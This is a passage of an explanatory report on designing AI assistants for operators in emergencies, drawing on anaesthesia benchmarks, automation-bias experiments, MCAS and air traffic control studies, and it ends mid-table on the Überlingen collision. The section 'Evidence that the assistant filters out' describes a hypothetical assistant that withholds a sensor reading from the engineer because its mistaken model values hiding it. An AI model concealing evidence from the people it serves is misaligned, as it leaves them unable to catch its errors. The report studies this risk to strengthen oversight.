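### Newer models, in anaesthesia

No AeroCopilotBench scores appear to be available for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. However, *AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and more than 30 other models on decisions from recorded surgical operations. In some tests, the model made one decision from a written description of the patient. In others, it made a series of decisions as the operation went on, requesting information and looking up medical knowledge as needed.

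GPT-6 Astra made a major or critical safety error in 3.4% of single decisions and 17.5% of those made in a series. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 9.4% and 24.3%. Part of the increase may come from the models having to gather information as well as decide in the series. Another AI model graded the decisions, and it agreed only moderately with anaesthetists on the safety of single decisions, so the single-decision figures are less certain.

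A series in these tests had about three decisions on average. If serious errors occurred independently at a rate of 17.5% per decision, about 44% of three-decision series would contain at least one (1 − 0.825³). The true share is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in difficult cases, as they did in the cockpit.

Speed was also a problem. The anaesthetist who advised the researchers set a 30-second response limit. GPT-6 Astra needed up to 74 seconds to complete 95% of its responses in a series. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed only 14 seconds and made serious errors in 19.2% of decisions, not many more than GPT-6 Astra. An anaesthetist with a rapidly bleeding patient might reasonably prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but both models make too many serious errors to act alone.

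Huang and colleagues also tested how much retrieval helps, using a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B. With every tool available, the model made serious errors in 32.5% of its decisions. That rate rose to 43.8% without the tools for looking up medical knowledge, and to 54.3% when the model could not request more information about the patient. Access to patient information helped more than access to medical knowledge, which is a good reason to connect an assistant to live readings as well as to a manual.

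### What the operator needs to see

An operator can check an assistant's procedure quickly only if the screen shows where it came from and how far it has got. For an engine fire in the PA-44, a shortened version could look like this:

| On the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Piper PA-44-180, right engine |
| Source | Pilot's handbook, page 3-11, engine fire in flight |
| Done | Fuel selector off, throttle at idle |
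| Left | Feather propeller, cut off fuel mixture, open cowl flap |

The source should link to the page, so that the pilot can compare the steps with the original wording. If the assistant found no page and is answering from general knowledge, the screen should show that. In the solvent plant, where the order of the shutdown steps changed last month, the operator also needs the date of the procedure. When the assistant adapts a step, it can show the handbook's version beside its own. A pilot would then see "cowl flap open" next to "cowl flap closed" and know that one must be wrong.

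Showing the aircraft type on the screen helps guard against advice meant for a different aircraft, such as the flap setting in Arnold and colleagues' experiment. On a twin-engine aircraft, the screen should also show which engine the advice applies to, because shutting down the healthy one can turn a manageable failure into a crash.

An assistant can keep a reliable list of completed steps only if it can check whether each step was done. Dion, Cardenas-Mancera and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence assessment of simulated cardiac arrest performance*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is no longer available, watch videos of six simulated resuscitations and fill in a checklist. It correctly marked 98% of the actions the team leader had performed as done, but only 58% of those the leader had omitted as missing. It caught every wrong dose of adrenaline but often missed delays,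 such as a late shock to the heart. When it credited an action that the experts had marked as omitted, it gave its confidence as 100 out of 100 nearly half the time.

A cockpit assistant can avoid much of this problem by reading switch positions directly. In an operating theatre, many steps leave no electronic record, so the assistant may have to ask the team whether a step has been done. It should keep the step on the list of remaining steps until it has confirmation. Rechecking a completed step takes a few seconds, but a step wrongly ticked off may never get done.

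## How should the design change when the assistant's information may be wrong?

How much an operator should trust a message depends on how often messages of that kind are right, which can differ greatly from the assistant's overall accuracy. For example, a hypothetical leak detector might give a warning on 95% of readings taken during a leak and 5% of readings taken when nothing is leaking. If 1% of readings are taken during a leak, then 10,000 readings will include 100 with a leak and 9,900 without one. The detector will give 95 true warnings and 495 false ones. It is right on 95% of readings, but only 16% of its warnings (95 of 590) are true.

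The general formula is:

share of warnings that are true = b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (how often the hazard is present), h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When hazards are rare, f matters much more than h. Catching every leak would raise the share of warnings that are true only from 16% to 17%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 28%.

A warning that is true 16% of the time is still useful, because it raises the estimated chance of a leak from 1% to 16%. That is a good reason to check for a leak, though perhaps not to shut down the plant. The absence of a warning is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 readings without one miss a leak, or about 1 in 1,900.

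### When is a check worth the time?

An operator should check a message if:

chance of error × share of errors the check catches × loss from an error > loss from the time the check takes

Suppose acting on a wrong message loses 100 points, a check catches 80% of errors, and the time spent checking loses 3 points. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points, which is more than the 3 it loses. At 97%, checking saves only 2.4 points, so the operator should act without checking. An operator who stops checking a very reliable assistant may therefore be making a sensible choice, even though they will occasionally act on a wrong message.

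When deciding whether to check the assistant, the operator should use the chance of error for the message just received. The leak detector's warnings are wrong 84% of the time. Even if an unnecessary shutdown loses only 20 points, checking a warning saves about 13, so the operator should check every one. When the detector is silent, the chance that it has missed a leak is about 0.05%, and checking each time would be worthwhile only if a missed leak lost more than about 7,000 points. Operators therefore have good reason not to check when the detector is silent, and designers cannot expect them to catch many of the assistant's misses.

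Taking time to check also becomes riskier as the deadline approaches, but the operator can sometimes reduce that risk by starting with a step that is easy to reverse. At the solvent plant, turning off the heater removes the most urgent danger and gives the operator time to radio the technician before closing the valve.

### When both miss the same hazard

An assistant that misses many hazards can still help an operator who misses different ones. Radpour (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* to dispute a test's conclusion that AI models were unsafe for laboratory work because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If an operator misses 20% of hazards, an assistant misses 40%, and their errors are independent, together they will miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4). But if the assistant misses 80% of the hazards that the operator misses, together they will miss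 16%, only slightly less than the 20% the operator would miss alone.

The individual error rates are the same in both cases, so a designer who tests the operator and the assistant separately cannot tell which case applies. The designer needs to test the assistant on the hazards that operators miss.

Radpour recognises that shared errors are the most dangerous kind, but expects human and AI errors to stay largely independent when the AI only advises. Radpour also treats false alarms as only "operational friction". That is reasonable in a laboratory, where a researcher can stop and look, but much less so in a control room where the operator has seven minutes to decide.

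An assistant can also create shared errors by making the operator less watchful. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events that required a button press. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and how to respond to them. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

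The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid and the student therefore missed the same event about 2.4 times in every 100 events, a figure that would have been about 0.2 if students with the aid had been as watchful as those without it. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

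### False engine fires

Skitka's aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of them, or 65%. They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more mistakes of both kinds.

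Professional pilots can make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to highly computerised cockpits. In one simulated flight, the aircraft's alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

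There is reason to act quickly on a fire message, since delay added to the damage at St. Louis. But under pressure the pilots did not glance at the other indicators first, even though by their own standard it was worth the time.

The procedure's format may also matter. Aviation Today cites another experiment in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. This is probably the engine-shutdown simulation in Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992). A checklist that has already registered a fault can seem to confirm it, although it may only be repeating the same signal.

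Skitka's next experiment tested 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member or giving people training that said they must verify the aid's output. People whose training explained automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But this training did not reduce the number of events people missed when the aid was silent.

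The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives the operator something specific to check at a specific moment, while nothing on the screen prompts the operator to look after a miss.

### How misses and false alarms change behaviour

Human factors researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is responding to a warning, from *reliance*, which is getting on with other work when there is no warning. False alarms should reduce compliance, so that operators respond slowly or not at all to a true warning. Misses should reduce reliance, so that operators watch the raw readings and their other work suffers.

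Experiments with simulated drones only partly support this division. An operator who has lost faith in an assistant because of its false alarms may also stop trusting it when it is silent. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues note that in alerting systems, false alarms have disrupted how people work with the system more than misses have. But a single miss can do more harm than a single false alarm, so a designer cannot choose a setting just because operators find it least annoying.

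A lower warning threshold catches more hazards and usually gives earlier warnings, but it also gives more false alarms.

### Graded warnings

A designer can soften this trade-off by using more than one level of warning. The invented leak detector could keep the same threshold but divide its warnings into "probable leak" and "possible leak" according to the strength of the evidence:

| | Readings with a leak | Readings without a leak | Chance of a leak |
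|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable leak" | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| "Possible leak" | 25 | 445 | 5% |
| No warning | 5 | 9,405 | 0.05% |

The detector still catches 95 of the 100 leaks and gives 495 false alarms, but nine in ten of the false alarms are now "possible" warnings. The operator can respond at once to a "probable" warning and glance at the flow figures after a "possible" one. If the designer removed the "possible" level to avoid false alarms, the detector would miss 30 leaks instead of 5.

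Graded warnings help only if operators respond differently to each level. The grading doesn't help operators who stop their other work for every "possible" warning, and those who learn to ignore these warnings will miss a quarter of the leaks. Warnings also interrupt other work, so researchers need to test graded warnings while people are doing another task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a traffic display warned them of possible conflicts. The researchers varied the alert's threshold, form and number of levels.

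More levels also take longer to learn and tell apart. An operator with only seconds to act can probably use no more than two, each calling for a clearly different response.

### Live confidence displays

Graded warnings show roughly how confident the assistant is. A live confidence display does this continuously and also covers diagnoses and advice. It helps because an overall reliability figure does not distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

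Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time in four-fifths of cases and 79% of the time in the rest, or 95% overall. With the same losses as before, an operator who knows only the overall figure should check every message, which gains an average of 1 point per message after subtracting the time spent checking. An operator who can see which cases are doubtful should check only those. Each of these checks gains 0.21 × 0.8 × 100 − 3 = 13.8 points, or an average of about 2.8 across all messages, so the operator gains almost three times as much with a fifth of the checks.

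In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 landing approaches in a moving simulator, with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a display of its current confidence.

Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they judged the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This may be the most important result, because a stalled wing and a stalled tailplane need opposite responses. A pilot who knows that the diagnosis is doubtful can use the first response to test it. This takes almost no extra time, but it depends on a few seconds of the wrong response doing no lasting harm.

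This is probably the best evidence for any remedy that changes what the operator sees, because the pilots were experienced and the experiment measured whether the aircraft stalled. But it comes from one experiment in one kind of emergency, and the display's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the confidence figure. An assistant can report 99% confidence and be wrong if its sensor is faulty or the situation is unlike anything in its training data. Rastogi and colleagues' experiment showed that a low figure doesn't fully protect people either.

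### Does explaining the advice help?

If an assistant shows how it reached its advice, the operator can look for mistakes directly. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 193 people, mostly students, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). On each of 120 missions, participants had 60 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Conditions on the route, such as a thunderstorm, changed these figures.

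An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles. It was reliable 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. Its mistakes came from leaving out a condition on the route or getting the condition's effect wrong. All participants saw the adviser's scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which conditions it had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each, so they could compare its calculation with the map.

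When the advice was correct, people both accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate in 94% of cases with the fuller explanation, compared with 88% with the shorter one. The improvement was largest with the less reliable adviser, whose correct advice people would otherwise have used less well.

The explanation did not solve the opposite problem, which is accepting wrong advice. When the adviser was 90% reliable, people rejected only 65% of its wrong recommendations with the full explanation and 67% with the shorter one. When the adviser was 65% reliable, they rejected 76% with the full explanation. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the explanation less closely when the adviser was usually right. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not record where people looked.

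Surprisingly, the fuller explanation saved time, with correct decisions taking an average of 13.5 seconds with it and 18.0 seconds without it. The adviser showed its calculations as symbols and numbers on a bar chart, and Gegoff and colleagues think written explanations would have taken longer. The time saved was also partly due to the task, because people without the explanation had to redo the calculations to find out whether the adviser had made a mistake. The explanation would not save time for an operator who would otherwise have acted without checking.

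An explanation can only help with advice that the assistant has given. It does nothing about a hazard the assistant has missed.

### Context before the recommendation

Another approach is to give operators the background to a decision before they see the recommendation, so that they can judge the recommendation against it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two studies, each of which asked 90 people recruited online to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. The AI was always right in the first study. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed under particular weather conditions that participants had to discover for themselves.

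One group of participants first saw three screens of context, which showed the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A second group saw the same screens and answered a question about each, and a third group saw no context. Everyone then looked at six charts of the proposed landing, made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

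When the AI was always right, context improved people's first decisions, but final decisions agreed with the AI about 90% of the time in every group because people without context changed their answers to match. This habit became harmful when the AI was 60% accurate. The more context people had, the less often they agreed with wrong recommendations, a statistically significant effect. But even the people who had engaged most with the context accepted about 40% of the wrong recommendations.

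Srivastava and colleagues' experiment shows that people catch more errors when they have relevant evidence. They present the method as a way of ordering information, but the experiment does not show whether evidence works better when shown first than when shown beside the recommendation, because the comparison group never saw the context and every group made its own decision before seeing the recommendation.

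The context was also unusually helpful because it included the weather, which caused the AI to fail. A designer who doesn't know how an assistant will fail cannot choose the context as well.

Participants had no time limit, and those with context reported more effort and mental demand. In an emergency, three screens and three questions could use much of the available time. The approach is more practical when the operator can learn the context beforehand. A plant operator who has followed the tank levels and maintenance work through a quiet shift already knows the context when the alarm sounds. This also offers some protection against misses, since an operator who knows what the plant should be doing may notice a problem before the assistant does.

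### One bad sensor and several warnings

All of this is harder when the other evidence comes from the same faulty source. MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, automatically pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too high. MCAS was conventional flight-control software, but an AI assistant that also relied on one sensor would have the same weakness.

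On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. On 10 March 2019, the difference on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 reached 59 degrees. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people in total.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, describes the effects of the false readings. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The speed and altitude displayed on the captain's side fell below those on the other side. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The Lion Air pilots countered it with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could start again five seconds later, and did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

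SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that on the Ethiopian flight, the speed on the captain's display dropped from 170 to 156 knots and the mark for the minimum safe speed rose to 170. One bad reading caused the display, the mark and the shaking column all to indicate that the aircraft was flying too slowly.

Several warnings can mislead an operator who doesn't know that they share a source. For example, suppose the odds of a stall are 1 to 100, and each warning is five times as likely in a stall as otherwise. Three independent warnings multiply the odds by 125 and raise the chance of a stall to 56%. But if all three depend on one sensor, the second and third add no evidence, and the chance is only about 5%. An operator who cannot see where the warnings come from cannot tell which calculation is right.

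Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the nose down by mistake. The tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure, so they also left out the shaking column and the alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow a memorised procedure that included switching off the electric motor MCAS used. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, did not match this assumption. The Lion Air crew started the checklist for disagreeing speed readings and never identified the problem that MCAS was causing. A test of an assistant's failures therefore has to start with the faulty input and include all its effects.

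The previous flight had the same fault and landed safely. Its captain noticed the automatic movement and switched off the motor. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for good. Switching it back on tested the diagnosis, much as the reversals by McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did.

The Ethiopian crew also appears to have used these switches, but the aircraft was still set to pitch down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Identifying the fault was not enough, because the false input had already left the aircraft hard to control.

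### Independent sensors

Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor, as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The aircraft had readings from two sensors, and comparing them would have exposed the fault without taking any of the pilots' time. However, no alert was available to tell the crew that the readings differed.

A second sensor can reduce either misses or false alarms, depending on how the designer combines the two. If two independent leak detectors each have a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate:

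| Rule | Leaks caught | False-alarm rate | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Warn if either detects a leak | 99.75% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Warn only if both do | 90.25% | 0.25% | 78% |

For an alert that only prompts the operator to look, it may be best to let either sensor trigger it. A program should require both sensors to detect the problem before it takes an action that could be dangerous, such as pushing an aircraft's nose down. When two sensors disagree, neither the program nor the operator can tell from those readings alone which one is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, or the operator can look for a different kind of evidence.

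These figures also hold only if the errors are independent. Two identical sensors can freeze in the same weather or share a wiring fault, and the same technician may have installed both incorrectly. Two different kinds of measurement, such as pressure and flow at the solvent plant, are less likely to fail together. A second AI model doesn't protect against shared sensor failures if it reads the same sensors as the first.

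### Showing where the data came from and how old they are

If an assistant showed the source of each warning, operators could see when several warnings depend on one sensor. Instead of three separate alerts, it could show "Left angle-of-attack sensor disagrees with right. Affected: stall warning, captain's speed and altitude." The NTSB recommended better tools to clarify and prioritize failure indications. Grouping alerts by cause would do both and give operators less to read, but the assistant would have to identify the common cause correctly.

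A sensor's history also affects how much its readings can be trusted. Technicians had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor the day before the crash, and the replacement's readings were off by about 21 degrees. The maintenance log did not record that the control column had shaken throughout the previous flight, or that the crew had needed the procedure for unwanted nose-down movement. An assistant could have marked the sensor as newly replaced and linked it to the previous flight's problems, but only if it had access to records of both.

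Old data can mislead as badly as a faulty sensor. If the pressure in Akintoye and Harrow's distillation column is rising by half a bar a minute, a reading from two minutes ago is 1 bar too low, and an operator who relies on it will think there are two more minutes to act than there are. A timestamp lets the operator correct for this, but the operator has to do the arithmetic, so it is better for the assistant to remove or grey out a reading once it is too old for the decision. The age limit should depend on how fast the reading can change. A temperature that drifts over hours can stay on the screen much longer than a pressure that can double in minutes.

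Labels showing the source and age of information have had less direct testing than confidence displays or explanations, and each adds something to read. A designer can limit the extra reading by showing these labels only when the source or age is unusual, for example when several alerts share one sensor or a reading has stopped updating.

### Evidence that the assistant filters out

Horvitz and Barry worried that an assistant with wrong probabilities would hide the evidence that they are wrong, and the invented halt-or-continue example shows how this can happen. If the tank is leaking, halting the burn is worth 80 and continuing is worth 0. If only the sensor is at fault, halting is worth 40 and continuing is worth 100.

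This time, the engineer intends to continue, and the computer has a reading that would persuade the engineer to halt. The computer puts the chance of a leak at 10%, so it values continuing at 90 and halting at 44. It calculates that revealing the reading would lose 46 points, so it leaves the reading out. If its model is wrong and the chance of a leak is actually 60%, halting is worth 64 and continuing only 40, so revealing the reading would have gained 24 points. A computer that is more confident in a mistaken diagnosis therefore assigns a lower value to the evidence that could correct it.

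Vista's models allowed for sensor failures, which prevents some of these mistakes, but no model includes every possible fault. A wrong user model can cause similar harm, because the assistant may leave out something it wrongly assumes the operator knows.

Designers can keep a small set of raw readings on the screen whatever the assistant concludes. They can also have the assistant show the strongest evidence against its diagnosis and its reason for discounting that evidence. A message such as "Probably a faulty gauge, but more solvent is entering the pipe than leaving it" would have made the operator at the solvent plant reconsider. Including the reason is important because a contrary reading alone could persuade the engineer to halt when the assistant is right.

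If this extra line takes two seconds to read and each second loses 2 points, showing it loses 4 points whenever the computer is right. When the computer is wrong in this way and the engineer recognises the error, showing the line gains 24 points minus those 4, or 20. The line is then worth showing if the chance of such an error is above one in six. A much smaller chance would justify it if the stakes were higher or the line were shorter. The designer has to estimate that chance from past failures, because it can't be worked out from the computer's diagnosis.

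### From commands to descriptions to silence

An assistant that can estimate its own reliability can also change the form of its messages. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions, so an assistant could give commands only when its confidence is high and otherwise describe the hazard. In the earlier invented example, commands were the better choice when the assistant was right more than 80% of the time. At 90%, the solvent plant's assistant would say "Turn off heater, then close valve". At 70%, it would say "Possible leak in solvent pipe, flow in exceeds flow out" and leave the choice to the operator.

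When even a description would do more harm than good, the assistant should replace its diagnosis with a short message such as "Leak detection unavailable", so that the operator knows to watch the readings. Operators normally take silence to mean that all is well, and students in Skitka's study missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce. The message can prevent such misses only when the assistant detects its own failure.

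Each step down gives the operator more work, often just when the situation is most difficult. The assistant should therefore step down early, while the operator still has time to take over. If its confidence hovers around the limit, it should not switch back and forth, because the operator loses time with every change working out what kind of message is on the screen. One solution is to set a higher limit for returning to commands than for leaving them, for example 85% to return and 80% to leave.

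### Which remedies take time during the emergency?

| Remedy | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms and wrong advice | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Fewer if either can give the warning | Fewer if both must agree | None, unless the sensors disagree |
| Graded warnings | Fewer, by making a low threshold tolerable | Less disruption from weak warnings | Less, if the operator treats the levels differently |
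| Live confidence | Could prompt the operator to watch the readings | Fewer stalls in the icing experiment | A glance |
| Explained advice | None | Better use of correct advice, but no clear gain on wrong advice | Less in one experiment, probably more if written |
| Context | May help the operator notice a hazard first | Fewer wrong recommendations accepted | Little if learned beforehand, possibly minutes if not |
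| Training about automation bias | None found | Fewer wrong instructions followed | None |

When a warning leaves five seconds to act, almost all the protection has to be in place beforehand, in the sensors, the threshold and the crew's training. A confidence mark may still help if it is part of the warning. With seven minutes, the operator at the solvent plant can also read a short explanation, look at the flow figures and call the technician. The order of these checks should depend on how much each could change the decision for the time it takes. The flow figures come first because they take only a few seconds to read and come from different instruments than the pressure gauge, which may be broken.

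## What should the operator tell the assistant, and who decides when they disagree?

If the technician at the solvent plant answers the radio and says she can smell solvent, the operator learns something that no sensor has measured. The assistant will continue to consider that the gauge may be faulty until the operator passes this on. The operator may also have taken steps that leave no electronic record, such as sending someone to close a valve by hand. Only the operator can say what the goal is, for example whether to save the batch or empty the pipe as fast as possible.

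*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) examines what could go wrong with an assistant for airport control towers, including what happens when such information is missing. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. If a flying school starts training flights without notice, the aircraft appear on the radar but not in the assistant's sequence. The controller has to create an electronic record for each one by hand, while the unexpected traffic is already making the job harder.

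The operator should tell the assistant something only if it would change the decision by enough to justify the time, which is the same test Horvitz and Barry use for what to show the operator. Suppose the assistant assumes that the plant's shut-off valve closes in one minute. It would calculate that the operator can wait until minute 11 to start closing the valve, when the real limit is minute 7. Saying "Valve sticks, allow five minutes" takes two or three seconds and corrects advice that could come four minutes too late. Telling the assistant that the pressure is falling would achieve nothing. The operator could also have entered the valve's closing time weeks earlier, which would have taken no time from the emergency.

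### Stating a goal

In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024), Hentati, Letouze and colleagues had six airline pilots try out a way of giving an assistant their goals. The pilots had to reroute or divert a flight from Marseille to Munich because of bad weather. They ranked passenger comfort, airline profitability and their own "cognitive comfort" on an on-screen triangle, and the assistant proposed routes that suited the ranking. The pilots could not trade away safety, which the screen showed as a grey bar fixed at 100%.

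The researchers compared three versions. The first always offered three routes. The second offered one route when the threat was minor and three otherwise. The third offered two routes, one chosen to spread the losses on the lower-ranked goals as evenly as possible and the other chosen by weighing those losses against the gain on the first goal.

Pilots decided faster with one route than with two or three, but they rated three routes most useful and one route least useful. Hentati and colleagues suspect that some pilots accepted the single route because it was offered, even if it was not the best one for them. Pilots therefore still needed a choice of routes after stating a goal, probably because three rankings cannot express everything a pilot cares about.

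The pilots also found "cognitive comfort" hard to interpret. If the operator and the assistant understand a goal differently, the assistant will search for the wrong thing, which is worse than having no goal. The study used a mock-up and six people and reports no decision times, so it provides little evidence of how many seconds the ranking takes or saves.

### Letting the assistant infer the goal

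Alternatively, the assistant can infer the operator's intentions from their actions, as CASSY, a cockpit assistant of the 1990s, did. According to *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), CASSY followed the progress of the flight, inferred the pilot's intentions and looked for actions that did not fit the situation. It could then alert the pilot, propose a correction or start a dialogue.

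If the assistant correctly infers what the pilot intends, the pilot doesn't have to spend time explaining it. But a mistake and a change of plan can look the same to the assistant. A pilot who descends early may have misread the clearance, or may be trying to get out of turbulence. If the assistant guesses wrong, it will either interrupt a pilot who is busy carrying out a sensible plan or let a mistake pass.

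The Cognitive Shadow, a more recent system also described by Causse and colleagues, learned how three experienced pilots decided whether to continue an unstable landing approach or abandon it. It alerts the pilot when a decision differs from the one it predicted. Its models of individual pilots predicted about 89% of decisions correctly, so a pilot who behaved as usual could expect an alert on about 11 in 100 decisions.

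Whether the assistant should ask or guess depends on which takes the pilot less time on average. Suppose a question takes four seconds to answer and a wrong guess takes 30 seconds to correct. Guessing then saves time if the assistant is wrong less than about 13% of the time (4 ÷ 30). This assumes that the pilot notices wrong guesses. The assistant can make that more likely by displaying what it has inferred, such as "Assuming diversion to Munich", so that the pilot can confirm it at a glance and has to act only if it is wrong.

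### What air traffic controllers asked for

Controllers often have plans they haven't told anyone about. A controller may delay an instruction to keep several landing orders possible, and an assistant that sees only an overdue task could interfere by completing it. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, asked controllers how an assistant should deal with this.

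The CODA assistant takes over routine tasks such as transponder code changes, but never separation, the job of keeping aircraft safely apart. It may suggest a speed change to smooth the traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. CODA has three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it proposes to take a task and waits for the controller's approval. In the third, it takes the task unless the controller objects.

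The prototype gave controllers five seconds to object. They called this "much too short" and asked for 10 seconds or, preferably, 15. They also wanted to be able to take back any task CODA had not yet started. They asked to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead and to have a symbol beside anything CODA had altered, and they did not want to spend their time checking its work.

These requests came from three workshops with eight experienced controllers, only two of whom attended the last one, where the complaint about the five seconds arose. The workshops did not measure performance, so 15 seconds is an untested preference. The complaint is still plausible, because a controller who is speaking to a pilot when the notice appears may need five seconds just to finish the sentence, and CODA would treat the lack of a response as consent.

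### Sharing the sky with a digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further, with a digital controller that gives instructions directly to aircraft. Within the same sector, it handles the flights it can and a human handles the rest. In one version that Böhm, Meier and colleagues describe in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, the digital controller guides all aircraft above about 36,500 feet. It involves the human when it cannot solve a problem or is guiding an aircraft below that height.

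Böhm and colleagues tested two screen designs for these requests with four controllers and six other experts. After a tone, the participant read the digital controller's plan, responded to it, and then looked back at a still picture of the traffic to find what had changed. Handling one request took about 19 seconds with either design. Participants missed about a third of the changes on the main picture, and when they noticed one, it took them nearly 14 seconds to find it. In real traffic, a controller who accepts a plan without noticing its effects could base the next instruction on an outdated understanding of the traffic.

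Participants liked the idea of a boundary at a fixed height but thought it impractical in an emergency. An aircraft with a failed engine may have to descend through the boundary at once, and the two controllers would then have to transfer it during the emergency. Participants also did not expect the digital controller to cope with complex situations, and preferred to guide the aircraft involved themselves.

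Human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic in simulations than the current maximum for a sector, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports this result as 125% of declared capacity and says European controllers took part. In DLR's earlier trials, a single controller with assistance tools but no digital colleague reached up to 80%.

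The improvement is large, as one would expect if a machine takes over many of the flights. But neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs, or how often aircraft came too close, and "up to" describes only the best result. The figure shows that the combination can handle such traffic in a simulator, but not how reliably.

If the digital controller failed while the sector was at 125%, a human who could manage 80% would be left with more than a third of the aircraft beyond that limit (45 ÷ 125 = 36%). This percentage is only a rough guide, because the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways. A sector that depends on a digital controller for its capacity needs a plan for when that controller fails, such as a second controller on call or a backup system that can keep the aircraft apart while the traffic thins out.

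### How long does it take to tell the assistant?

| Way of telling | Operator's time in the emergency | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Enter facts and goals beforehand | None | They may be out of date |
| Speak a short observation | 2 or 3 seconds | The assistant may mishear it |
| Review a proposal and respond | About 19 seconds in the DLR test | The operator misses other changes |
| Object to an action | 5 seconds in CODA, though controllers wanted 10 to 15 | The assistant takes silence as consent |
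| Let the assistant infer it | None if the inference is right | Nobody notices a wrong inference |

A pilot with a collision warning has no time for any of the middle three. At the solvent plant, the operator could review one proposal and add several spoken observations within the seven minutes, though each would take attention from watching the plant and talking to the technician. Operators should enter stable facts in advance, let the assistant read switch positions and other actions directly, and use speech for what nobody could have entered earlier.

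Even after sharing everything with the assistant, the operator may have good reason to reject its advice, and then somebody has to decide what to do.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds:

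| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, whose crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
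| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

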